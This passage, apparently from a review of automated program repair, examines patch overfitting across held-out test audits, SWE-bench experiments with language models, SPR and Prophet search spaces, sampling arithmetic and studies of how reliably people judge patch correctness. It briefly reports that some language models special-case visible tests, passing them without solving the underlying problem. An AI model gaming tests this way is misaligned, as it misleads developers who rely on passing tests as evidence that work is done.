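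The share of patches that passed all the held-out tests ranged from 13.8 per cent for PAR to 46.1 per cent for SimFix. The average patch passed about 96 per cent of the tests, much higher than the scores on the student programs, but the unpatched programs already passed 98.3 per cent on average. Motwani and colleagues then took each system's best patch for each bug, 137 in all. Of these, 48 improved the held-out score, 50 left it unchanged and 39 lowered it.

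The researchers argue that held-out tests never fail a correct patch, though they can miss a wrong one. This holds only if the developers' version gives the only acceptable output for every test input. They concede that their test suites may favour patches that behave like the developers' fix, so a few of the patches that failed could be legitimate alternatives.

Larger test suites led to better patches in this study too, but the effect was extremely small. Suites with higher coverage led to very slightly worse patches. Developer-written tests usually led to better patches than generated tests did. The benefit of adding tests is much less certain than the 2015 results suggested, at least for the kinds and numbers of tests that these researchers could supply.

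### The same question for language models

Ahmed and colleagues used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A system called Agentless produced the initial patch for each task. It has the model narrow down the location of the fault from files to functions to lines, write several candidate edits, and then selects one with the help of tests. A second system, e-Otter++, had the model write a new test from the issue text, without seeing the developers' fix. The new test should fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. SWE-bench's own tests stayed hidden and gave the final verdict. (The paper calls the generated tests "white-box" and the hidden ones "black-box", according to whether the repair system can see them, which is not how the 2015 study used the words.)

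With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the initial patches made the generated test go from failing to passing, but 50 of these (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches (33.0 per cent) failed them. The generated tests had so far been used only to filter finished patches, not to change them, so these figures don't correspond to the results for GenProg, which searches for code that passes the tests it has.

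The closer match is the next stage, refinement, which dealt with the tasks where the generated test had not gone from failing to passing. There were 220 of these with Claude. The model received the test, the functions that the patch had changed and the output from running the test on the old and new code. It decided whether the code or the test was at fault and rewrote that part. The system scored each pair of patch and test as

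score = (*F* + *P* + *C*) / 3,

where *F* is 1 if the test fails on the old code, *P* is 1 if it passes on the patched code, and *C* is the share of the changed lines that the test runs. A new pair replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The loop stopped when the test went from failing to passing, or after 15 rounds.

| Model | Patches | Pass the generated test | Also pass the hidden tests | Fail the hidden tests | Share failing |
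|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before refinement | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| | added by refinement | 22 | 8 | 14 | 64% |
| | total after refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | before refinement | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| | added by refinement | 22 | 9 | 13 | 59% |
| | total after refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

The rows for added patches are the second total minus the first. Refinement did not change the original 229 Claude patches, so the same 50 still failed the hidden tests. It added 22 patches that passed the generated test, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. The new failure rate is (50 + 14) / (229 + 22), or 25.5 per cent. The rate rose by less than four points only because refinement added so few patches.

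### What revising against a test changed

The added patches come from different tasks, so the table doesn't show that revising a patch against a test makes it worse. In these tasks the initial patch had failed the generated test, which means at least one of the two was probably wrong. Many of the tests were likely at fault. With Claude, e-Otter++ writes a valid test, one that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, for only 63 per cent of tasks. Yet in 18 of the 22 successful refinements the model changed only the code, and code rewritten to satisfy a mistaken test is likely to be wrong, however capable the model is.

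A better comparison follows the same tasks before and after revision. Ahmed and colleagues report that seven of Claude's 22 refined patches passed the hidden tests, though their totals imply eight. One of the seven tasks already had a passing patch, and two other tasks went from resolved to unresolved, so the net gain was four. If both losses were among the 22, as the paper's wording suggests, three of those tasks had a passing patch before revision and seven did afterwards.

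Revision resolved four more of the 449 tasks, but the share of overfitting patches also rose. Before revision, the wrong patches in this group failed a visible test, which would have warned a developer to look again. After revision, about 15 wrong patches passed it. Four more resolved tasks is a small gain if developers merge any patch that passes, though someone who reviews every patch carefully might still want them.

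The experiment lacks a control that would isolate the effect of the test, such as giving the model the same number of further attempts without any test result. As a partial control, the researchers repeated the refinement without showing the model the test, and then also without the extra guidance on what to change. Fewer patches passed the generated test, but most of those that did were still wrong. With Claude, 13 of 18 were wrong in the first condition and 8 of 14 in the second; with GPT-4o, 12 of 17 and 11 of 16 were wrong. The groups are too small to rank the conditions, but they suggest that a model can overfit to a test it has not been shown, because a loop that retries until the test passes will keep any patch that passes, whether or not it is correct.

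Ahmed and colleagues conclude that automated repair no longer does more harm than good on average, although it can still do harm. The exact rates are less reliable than this conclusion. SWE-bench's hidden tests reject some valid patches and accept some wrong ones, so the true number of overfitting patches could be lower or higher than 50 or 64. The tasks are all in Python, the researchers did not check whether the models had memorised any of the solutions, and much stronger models have since replaced both models they used.

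### Showing the model the benchmark's own tests

In a final experiment, the researchers replaced the generated tests with SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, which reproduce the reported bug, and kept the pass-to-pass tests hidden. Among the patches that passed the visible tests, only 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8 per cent) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3 per cent) failed the hidden ones.

The rates were lower partly because the visible tests were now valid, so the model was no longer fitting its code to mistaken ones. But the check was also weaker, because the remaining hidden tests could detect only damage to behaviour that had worked before. An incomplete fix that passed the visible tests would count as resolved, such as a patch that made the February function return 29 only in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that patches might be overfitting to the benchmark's tests in ways they could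 not measure.

Some models special-case visible tests, writing code that passes those tests without solving the general problem. Ahmed and colleagues found examples among their refined patches but did not measure how often this happened.

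## Why wrong patches outnumber right ones among those that pass

The audit of GenProg examined only the patches that its search had returned, so it did not show how many other patches would have passed the same tests. Long and Rinard (2016) investigated this for two of their own repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They ran both systems on the 69 genuine bugs in GenProg's benchmark, let each search continue after its first passing patch, and collected every patch that passed.

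### How SPR and Prophet build and order patches

Both systems rank the program's statements by how likely they are to be at fault, as Kali does, and the standard versions take the top 200. They apply a fixed set of changes to each. They can tighten or loosen the condition of an `if`, make a statement run only under a new condition, or insert a conditional jump or return. They can also initialise memory, swap one variable, constant or function for another, or copy in an existing statement and alter a value in it.

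In the standard versions, a new condition can only check whether a variable equals, or does not equal, a value it took while the failing tests ran. Suppose the February function had an `if` that should return 29 in leap years but never did. If the failing test uses the year 2024, SPR could loosen the condition with `year == 2024`. It could not add the full leap-year rule, because it cannot write a condition that checks divisibility by 4.

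To save time, both systems first insert a placeholder for the condition and look for a sequence of true and false values that would make the tests pass. They search for an actual condition only if such a sequence exists.

SPR and Prophet search the same patches in different orders. SPR follows hand-written rules, starting with patches that change only an existing condition. Prophet tries patches in order of their score, highest first. The scores come from a statistical model fitted to patches that human developers wrote in the past. The model uses features of the change and the code around it, such as how the program uses the values that the patch touches.

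### Counting the patches that pass

Long and Rinard built 16 versions of the search space by varying the number of statements (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and switching two extensions on or off. One allowed richer conditions, including "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables, and the other allowed short expressions as replacement values. For 24 of the 69 bugs, at least one of the spaces contained a correct patch. They ran both systems on those 24 bugs in every space, for up to 12 hours each time, and decided themselves which plausible patches were correct.

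In the standard search space, SPR found 2,558 plausible patches for programs other than PHP, of which 8 were correct, or about 320 wrong patches for each correct one. For PHP, it found 197, of which 15 were correct, or about 12 wrong for each correct one. Prophet's ratios were similar. When the search space included richer conditions, SPR found 10,823 plausible patches outside PHP, but only 6 were correct, or about 1,800 wrong for each correct one.

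Long and Rinard attribute PHP's lower ratio to its test suite, which has 8,471 tests. None of the other programs has more than 773. For three PHP bugs, every plausible patch the systems found was correct.

The ratios are totals, so a few bugs with very many plausible patches may dominate them. They also leave out the 45 bugs for which no space contained a correct patch, and any plausible patch for those bugs would be wrong. Every patch Long and Rinard accepted as correct matched the developers' fix. Long and Rinard may have missed patches that were correct in another way, but they would have had to miss hundreds to bring the ratio outside PHP close to one to one. Wu and colleagues caution that the ratios are specific to these systems and do not carry over to language models.

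### How a larger search space can repair fewer bugs

A repair system can find a correct patch only if its search space contains one, which seems to favour larger spaces. Long and Rinard found the opposite once the space grew beyond a certain size. Adding their PHP and other results together gives these totals for Prophet on the 24 bugs:

| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | First passing patch correct | First passing patch wrong | Nothing passed in 12 hours |
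|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The second and third rows show two separate reasons why Prophet made fewer correct repairs in larger search spaces. Richer conditions did not add a correct patch to the space for any additional bug or cause more timeouts, but for four more bugs Prophet found a passing but wrong patch before it found a correct one. Going from 200 to 2,000 statements also reduced correct repairs by four, but this time the number of timeouts rose by four and the number of wrong first patches stayed the same. The largest space contained a correct patch for all 24 bugs, but Prophet returned a correct patch first for only six.

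Weak tests also add to the delay, because a system can discard a patch as soon as one test fails but has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes every test.

SPR also did worse in the largest space, where its first patch was correct for 7 bugs, compared with 11 in the standard space. But richer conditions alone did not worsen its results at 200 statements, even though they quadrupled the number of plausible patches. Presumably, SPR ranked most of the extra wrong patches after the patch it returned.

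### What repeated sampling does to the share of correct patches

A language model samples patches rather than listing them in a fixed order. If a patch fails the tests, a simple system samples another. Let *c* be the probability that a sampled patch is correct and passes the tests, and *w* the probability that it is wrong and passes. A sampled patch then fails the tests with probability 1 − *c* − *w*.

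For the first accepted patch to be a correct one on attempt *i*, the tests must reject *i* − 1 patches and then pass a correct one. The probability of this is (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*i*−1</sup> × *c*. Adding up attempts 1 to *k* gives

P(a correct patch is accepted within *k* attempts) = [*c* / (*c* + *w*)] × [1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

The first factor, the probability that an accepted patch is correct, does not depend on *k*. The second factor, the probability that the tests accept at least one patch, rises towards 1 with more attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that collects all the passing candidates and picks one at random.

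More attempts at a single task make an accepted patch more likely but don't change the chance that it is correct. Across a mixture of tasks, more attempts reduce the share of accepted patches that are correct. Suppose there are 1,000 easy tasks with *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.05, and 1,000 hard tasks with *c* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.05. An accepted patch is correct 91 per cent of the time on an easy task and 17 per cent of the time on a hard one.

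| Attempts allowed | Patches accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 510 | 100 | 84% |
| 10 | 1,461 | 986 | 475 | 67% |
| no limit | 2,000 | 1,076 | 924 | 54% |

After ten attempts, the system has a patch for almost every easy task, and nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. Unlimited further attempts add 90 correct patches and 449 wrong ones. A benchmark that reports only the number of tasks with a passing patch would show steady improvement.

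The calculation assumes that the tests stay fixed, that the system stops at the first pass, and that attempts at the same task are independent. In the refinement loop that Ahmed and colleagues tested, a failed attempt influences the next one, so *c* and *w* can change between attempts.

Attempts are often not independent, either. *EGSS* (2026), a paper on choosing among coding agents' attempts, describes several attempts converging on the same plausible but wrong fix. Picking the most common patch would then select that wrong fix. On the hard tasks above, wrong passing patches are five times as common as correct ones, so voting would help only if the wrong ones differed from one another.

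### Evidence from language models

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested repeated sampling on two sets of short Python programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger extended test suites to check which of those were correct. On HumanEval, they generated at least 200 programs per task with each model.

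The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues say this happened because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, so the hard ones were left for the later attempts, as in the example above. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why.

They also fitted a model with two types of task, easy and hard, to Llama 3.1 8B's results. Llama was right 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58 per cent of the total, and 13 per cent of the time on hard ones. A quarter of all wrong programs passed the tests. With these values in the formula, 84 per cent of accepted programs would be correct after one attempt and 72 per cent with no limit on attempts. The decline is smaller than in the invented example because Llama's success rate on hard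 tasks is higher.

Further attempts are worthwhile only if a wrong program does little enough harm. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm *L*, another attempt gains *c* − *wL* on average, which is positive only when *L* is less than *c*/*w*. For Llama's hard tasks, that limit is about 0.6. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

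If a weak model's accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o.

Iyengar tested 17 models on HumanEval and found that a larger share of the stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication. It looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two studies divide by different totals. Suppose GPT-4o is right 90 per cent of the time and Vicuna 10 per cent. Then wrong programs make up about 3 per cent of GPT-4o's passing programs and 12 per cent of Vicuna's, because GPT-4o makes far fewer mistakes.

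*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check of the effect of late successes, using mathematics problems. It grouped the problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution. Human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28 per cent wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35 per cent where it had needed three or four, and 49 per cent where it had needed five to eight. The exact rates are a poor guide to patches, because a mathematical solution can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, but the share of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

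Repository tasks also vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar found that none of 175 submitted systems resolved 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that fewer than 5 per cent of the systems resolved another 41. An agent that keeps sampling until a patch passes will spend most of its later attempts on tasks like these.

### Ranking by something other than the tests

The ceiling of *c*/(*c* + *w*) applies when a system cannot tell passing patches apart. A second source of information can raise it. If a further check keeps a proportion *a* of the correct passing patches and *b* of the wrong ones, the share correct becomes *ac*/(*ac* + *bw*). In the example, a check that kept 80 per cent of the correct patches and 20 per cent of the wrong ones would raise the share correct with unlimited attempts from 54 to 71 per cent. With only one attempt per task, it would cut the number of correct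 patches from 510 to 408, because the system could not replace the correct patches that the check discarded.

Prophet's ranking is an example of such information. With the same candidates and tests in the standard space, Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 bugs and SPR's for 11. Long and Rinard also calculated the results for a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per bug and stops at a correct one. Outside PHP, the developer would find correct patches for 5 bugs after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order. In random order, the expected result was 2.1 bugs after about 76 patches. For PHP the difference was only 11 bugs against 10.4, because there were far fewer wrong patches to rank below the correct ones.

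A very large search space still hurt Prophet's results, even though Prophet learns from human patches. In the largest space, it repaired 6 bugs and SPR repaired 7.

Long and Rinard point to ClearView, an earlier system, as another case. ClearView observed normal runs of Firefox and recorded conditions that always held. When an attack violated one of these conditions, it built patches to enforce that condition. It stopped attacks on 9 of 10 vulnerabilities, trying at most three patches for each. Stopping an attack while the browser keeps running is an easier standard than correctness, but the small number of patches tried shows that information beyond the test suite can narrow a search considerably.

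Results for coding agents are mixed. A patch selector should at least beat a random choice among the sampled patches, and it cannot beat a choice made with the benchmark's own hidden tests. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses both reference points to evaluate a selector that ranks 16 patches per task against criteria written by a model. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), most model-based selectors did worse as the number of candidate patches grew, and even the best did much worse than selection with the hidden tests.

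*SWE-World* (2026) reports a much better result from a model trained to predict test results. Using it to choose among eight patches raised the resolution rate on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0 to 68.2 per cent, and the rate was still rising at eight. Two other trained selectors reached only about 59.5 per cent on the same patches, and one of them stopped improving at around five. All these scores rely on SWE-bench's hidden tests, so they don't measure whether a selector also favours wrong patches that those tests miss.

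Tests written by a model can also be the second source of information. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that both generated tests and a trained selector improved the choice among about 26 patches per task. But for a small group of tasks, up to 10 per cent of generated tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones, which made wrong patches rank higher.

Iyengar used R2E-Gym's patches to measure how a strict check affects the resolution rate when there are few attempts. With one patch per task, submitting it only if a model gave it at least an even chance of being correct lowered the rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. His method for choosing the threshold used no check for a single patch, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The resolution rate counts a wrong patch the same as a missing one, so a project for which a wrong patch is worse than none might want the strict check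 even for a single patch.

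## How reliable human judgments of patch correctness are

Long and Rinard judged the correctness of SPR's and Prophet's patches themselves, as Qi and colleagues had done for GenProg's. A single such study gives little idea of how often its judgements are wrong. Finding out requires different people to judge the same patches, which several research groups have done for Defects4J, a collection of 357 real bugs from five open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with the developers' fix and a test suite in which at least one test fails.

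### An audit by the tools' own developers

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Xuan and colleagues, 2018) ran three repair systems on 224 of these bugs. The systems were jGenProg and jKali, which are Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, which changes `if` conditions or adds new ones. Each system stopped at its first passing patch, and together they produced 84 patches for 47 bugs.

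One researcher, the analyst, compared each patch with the developers' fix, which the study assumed to be correct. A patch counted as correct if it was identical to that fix or had the same effect on the program. The analyst then explained the verdict to a second researcher in a live session. If the two agreed, they published a short justification. If they disagreed or had doubts, they labelled the patch "unknown". Some patches took a couple of minutes and others several hours, and the whole audit took more than ten full days of work.

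| System | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Between 13 per cent of the 84 patches (if all the unknown ones are wrong) and 27 per cent (if they are all right) are correct. If the study had allowed only "correct" or "incorrect" as verdicts, it would have reported a single figure in that range, and readers could not have seen how much it depended on the doubtful cases.

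Martinez and colleagues say they could not judge the 12 patches they labelled unknown because they lacked expertise in what the programs do. Their ratings of how hard each patch was to assess only partly support this. They rated only four of the 12 "expert", meaning that they could not validate the patch, and they rated two as easy. They also rated four other patches "expert" but still labelled them incorrect, so the distinction between incorrect and unknown was evidently less clear than it appears from the counts.

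Some wrong patches are easy to recognise. A method in the Commons Math library should return an array of random samples, but it crashed on certain mixtures of data types. jKali deleted the line that puts the samples into the array, so the patched method returns an array of the right length with nothing in it. The failing test's only assertion checked the length.

Recognising a correct patch can take more work. In the Commons Lang library, stopping a suspended stopwatch overwrote its saved stop time. The developers' fix sets a new stop time only if the stopwatch's state is "running". Nopol's patch sets one only if the saved stop time is less than 1. The two conditions hold in exactly the same cases, but a reader couldn't tell that from the changed lines alone. They match because the program keeps the stop time at −1 while the stopwatch runs and changes it to a time in milliseconds on suspension.

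The audit's authors acknowledge two weaknesses, that they had built all three systems and that they did not measure how often two people would independently reach the same verdict. The reviewer heard the analyst's reasoning before giving an opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would have been.

### Thirty-five outside developers

To check labels like these, Le, Bao and colleagues recruited 35 professional developers with no connection to the repair tools (*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, 2018). Thirty-three worked for two large software companies and two for an educational institution, all on projects written mainly in Java. They averaged 3.5 years of experience, and some had only one year.

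The researchers drew 189 patches at random from three published collections, including the one by Martinez and colleagues. Nopol produced 95 of the patches, and seven other repair systems produced the rest. The patches covered 13 projects, six of them in Defects4J. Each patch already had a label from researchers who had developed one of the tools. Le's research group had labelled one of the three collections, so the study was partly a check on the group's own work.

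The developers worked in seven groups of five, each with a similar mix of junior and senior members, and everyone in a group received the same patches. A web page showed the generated patch and the fix by the project's own developers, with links to the full source files, the project's repository, and the code and output of the failing tests. Participants answered the question "Is the generated patch semantically equivalent to the correct patch?" with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They therefore did not judge directly whether the generated patch met the project's needs.

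Each developer agreed to spend up to an hour on the task. Five judgements for each of 189 patches would make 945, but the paper reports 750, so some patches probably received fewer than five. Even with 750 judgements, the average one took less than three minutes. Assuming eight-hour days, Martinez and colleagues had spent about an hour on each patch.

Reviewers agreed unanimously on 118 of the 189 patches (62.4 per cent), judging 95 incorrect and 23 correct. For another 37, at least one reviewer didn't know and the rest said the patch was incorrect. In total, 187 patches had a majority verdict, with 152 judged incorrect and 35 correct.

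Raw agreement can look impressive when most patches are wrong, because two people who both say "incorrect" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of patches on which two reviewers agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer called 80 per cent of patches incorrect at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. Reviewers who actually agreed on 90 per cent would then have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The average kappa for pairs of reviewers in the study was in fact 0.691. A widely used scale calls this "substantial", and Le and colleagues compare it to the agreement behind well-regarded datasets in text retrieval.

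The overall figure does not show that reviewers disagreed more often about patches judged correct than about those judged incorrect. Leaving aside the "I don't know" answers, they disagreed on 12 of the 35 patches that most of them judged correct and on 20 of the 152 that most judged incorrect. The patches judged correct determine how many bugs a tool can claim to have fixed.

Some of the disagreement came from haste or slips. After the study, the researchers wrote to 11 developers who had each voted against a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them that they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to the majority's. The other three kept theirs. One was unsure about a complicated expression, one thought a small difference mattered, and one accepted a patch because its purpose was similar to that of the developers' fix. The researchers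 asked nobody in a majority to look again, so the exercise could not reveal mistakes by majorities.

### The majority against the authors

The developers' majority verdicts matched the original authors' labels for 166 of the 187 patches, or 88.8 per cent. Le and colleagues conclude that authors' labels are fairly reliable, but their counts support this much better for wrong patches than for correct ones.

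| Authors' label | Majority said incorrect | Majority said correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 33 | 43 |
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 | 135 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The developers rejected 10 of the 43 patches (23 per cent) that authors had called correct, but disputed only 2 of the 135 that authors had called incorrect. Most of the 88.8 per cent agreement comes from wrong patches, which are numerous and comparatively easy to agree on. The result is similar for the 118 patches on which the developers were unanimous, where they rejected six of the 29 that authors had called correct.

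These mismatches may not be the authors' mistakes, since the majority could also be wrong. Tests offer some independent evidence. Le and colleagues ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, on the same 189 patches. Like the held-out tests of Motwani and colleagues, both relied on the project developers' fixed version for the right answers. DiffTGen exposed 27 patches as wrong and Randoop 31, for a total of 51 different patches. The developers who judged the patches had called all 51 incorrect, while authors had labelled three of them unknown and one correct. The one labelled correct was jGenProg's patch for the bug Math-73, from the audit by Martinez and colleagues.

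However, the generators missed most of the wrong patches. DiffTGen identified 18 per cent of them and Randoop 20 per cent, roughly in line with the figure of under a fifth in the paper's summary, but together they identified a third. If researchers had counted a patch as correct whenever neither tool showed it was wrong, their labels would have agreed only weakly with the majority verdicts (a kappa of about 0.15).

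### Generated tests for 638 patches

A larger study, *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019), found generated tests much more useful. It used 638 patches for Defects4J from 14 repair systems. The systems' developers had labelled 257 correct and 381 overfitting.

For each bug, the researchers ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, 30 times each on the version with the developers' fix. The tests checked exceptions (error signals that interrupt normal execution) as well as output values. The researchers ran each test three times on the same version and discarded any that failed as unreliable. They then ran the remaining tests, about 4.5 million, on the generated patches and counted a patch as overfitting if it failed even one test.

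Tests generated by EvoSuite and Randoop caught 274 of the 381 patches that authors had labelled overfitting (72 per cent). EvoSuite's tests alone caught 248, and Randoop's caught 118. Le and colleagues had not used EvoSuite in this way. DiffTGen uses it to create inputs but compares only certain output values, so it misses patches that crash or raise the wrong exception.

The detection rate also depends on which patches are tested. DiffTGen, run with the same main settings in both studies, detected 18 per cent of the wrong patches in the first and 38 per cent in the second. Rates varied between projects too. The combined tests detected only 9 of 37 wrong patches in the Closure compiler, where the generators had trouble building suitable inputs and reaching private code.

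Ye and colleagues did not recheck the 381 overfitting labels by hand, so some of the 107 patches their automated method missed may be correct patches with the wrong label. Still, it's hard to accept their claim that the method is more reliable than manual assessment. Used alone on all 638 patches, it would have passed 348, including the 107 that authors had labelled overfitting. It was best at finding mistakes among patches that people had already approved.

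### One labelling error and one false alarm

Of the 257 patches labeled "correct", 16 failed at least one generated test. At least two researchers discussed each failure, and they concluded that ten of the patches were wrong and six were correct. They sent the failing tests for the ten to the original authors, who agreed that all ten labels were mistakes. Five of those who replied said they had overlooked the inputs in question or given them too little thought.

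Two of the ten errors involve Lang-43, a bug in code that reads a text pattern one character at a time. The developers added the statement `next(pos)`, which moves the reading position forward, inside an `if` block that runs only when escaping is on and the current character is a quotation mark. The repair system CapGen produced three patches that add the same statement. One puts it where the developers did, but the other two put it one or two lines earlier, before the `if`, so the position moves forward even when the condition is false. The researchers who built CapGen had labelled both misplaced versions correct. On ten generated tests, they ran out of memory while the developers' version worked normally.

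The two misplaced patches contain the right statement and advance the position exactly once when the condition is true. A reader has to consider the case where the condition is false to see the fault.

One of the false alarms concerns Math-93, a bug in a calculation with logarithms. A patch from a system called ACS computed the logarithm of *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. The developers instead added up the logarithms of those numbers, which is mathematically the same. In the same change, they sped up the function by having it return stored answers when *n* is below 20. For *n* = 10, the stored answer is 15.104412573075516, and the ACS patch returns 15.104412573075518. The patch failed a test that required exact equality because the two values differ in the seventeenth digit.

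In one of the other false alarms, the generator set a tolerance to about −1,397, which makes no sense because the program compares the tolerance with absolute values. Two patches raised the expected exception, but from a different function. The remaining two exposed limitations in the developers' own fixes. One of these patches reports an invalid number that the developers' version silently ignores, so it is arguably the better fix.

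Ye and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6 in 257, or 2.3 per cent. But 160 of the 257 patches matched the developers' fix except in formatting and comments, so they could fail these tests only by accident. Of the 97 that differed, the tests raised false alarms on six (6 per cent) and exposed ten (10 per cent) that had been mislabelled as correct. Alarms about patches labelled correct were therefore right in 10 of 16 cases, often enough to justify rechecking a patch but not to decide whether it is correct.

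The researchers also read the other 81 patches that differed from the developers' fix and judged two more of them wrong. Both check whether a number is invalid before checking that it exists, so if the number is missing, they raise a different exception from the one the developers intended. This judgment is hard to reconcile with one of the false alarms, where the researchers accepted a patch that crashed on an illegal input the developers' version could handle. The researchers say these decisions were difficult because the field has no uniform criteria, and that other criteria could lead to different verdicts.

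### How the errors affect earlier results

Four of the ten labelling errors came from the audit by Martinez and colleagues. One was the Math-73 patch, which the outside developers had already rejected. Correcting all four reduces the number of correct patches from 11 to 7 and the number of correctly repaired bugs from 9 to 6. jGenProg and Nopol had tied with five correct patches each, but after the corrections jGenProg has four and Nopol two.

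Martinez and colleagues had originally rated one of the four patches easy and three of medium difficulty, so the ratings would not have helped anyone find these errors. Martinez and Monperrus, who had taken part in the original audit, were among those who later exposed the errors, so they were correcting their own labels.

With counts this small, a few labeling mistakes can determine which tool appears better. Much later research has tried to make labels more accurate or predict them automatically. *Decided or Open?* (2026) takes the existing labels as given and examines which comparisons between tools they are enough to settle.

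### The developers' fix as the standard

All three Defects4J studies judged patches by comparing them with the developers' fix, but resembling that fix is not the same as being correct. The Math-93 alarm shows that a fix can include changes unrelated to the bug, and others among the six show that it can have faults of its own. There may also be several good ways to repair a bug. For *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) collected 177 patches that earlier studies had reported as correct. Wu and colleagues note that 45 of these, about a quarter, differed in code from the developers' patches, and that some changed a different part of the program.

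When a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix, reviewers should inspect the difference before judging the patch. Ye and colleagues did this for their 16 alarms and kept six correct patches that would otherwise have been rejected. PatchDiff, a later method for checking coding agents' patches, also relies on people to interpret the differences it finds, and lets them answer "uncertain". The developers' fix is usually the best record of the intended behavior, and without it a reviewer would have to reconstruct the requirements from the code and the bug report.

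Inspection doesn't help when the generated patch and the developers' fix share the same fault. Tests based on the fix would pass, and a reviewer asked whether the two are equivalent would rightly answer yes, so the published counts would include the patch as correct.

### Written rules and formal specifications

Researchers who agree to accept patches that do the same thing as the developers' fix may still disagree about what "the same" means. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020), which assessed 16 Java repair systems, aimed to write down the rules that researchers had been applying implicitly. It counts a patch as correct only if it is identical to the developers' or falls under one of ten listed rules, with further rules published online. The fifth rule, for example, treats an ACS patch that inserts the code for a boundary check directly as equivalent to the developers'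 fix, which calls an existing function to do the check. *A critical review on the evaluation of automated program repair systems* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also examines how researchers evaluate repair systems.

Written rules make a verdict easier to challenge, because a critic can ask which rule justified it, and they help different studies apply the same standard. But someone still has to decide whether a patch satisfies the rule. A reviewer using the boundary rule must check that the inserted code covers the same cases as the function, and could make a mistake like the one with Lang-43 while doing so. A rule that allowed a statement to move by a line or two would have approved both misplaced patches. The list can also be too narrow, since a correct patch that no rule describes will not receive a "correct" label. The paper says its rules are not exhaustive and asks other researchers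 to add to them.

A formal specification states in a precise language what a program must do, for instance that a sorting function's output is in ascending order and contains the same items as its input. A verification tool can then try to prove a patch correct without comparing it to a reference patch. Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, assembled a set of Java programs with verified specifications and buggy versions that each contain exactly one bug. They ran seven well-studied repair tools on the buggy versions and found that about 59 per cent of the patches were correct.

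This is far above the 13 per cent that Martinez and colleagues found, but the two studies used different programs and tests, and mostly different tools, so the difference is weak evidence about whether human reviewers are too strict. *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* also judged patches against formal specifications, with less favourable results. It examined patches from GenProg, Angelix, AutoFix and Nopol for the student programs that Smith and colleagues had used, and reported that the tools were much more likely to accept a wrong patch than to produce a correct one. Larger suites of about 100 and 1,000 tests reduced overfitting but yielded few new correct repairs, and some tools produced fewer correct repairs than before.

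Checking a patch against a specification can give a firmer verdict than a reviewer who has three minutes, but only on the behaviour specified. Nilizadeh and colleagues found that patches could also change a program's complexity, which is a separate problem from overfitting. Most real projects have no full specification. To write one for a Defects4J bug, somebody would have to decide what the program should do in the cases that reviewers dispute.

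### Whether authors favour their own tools

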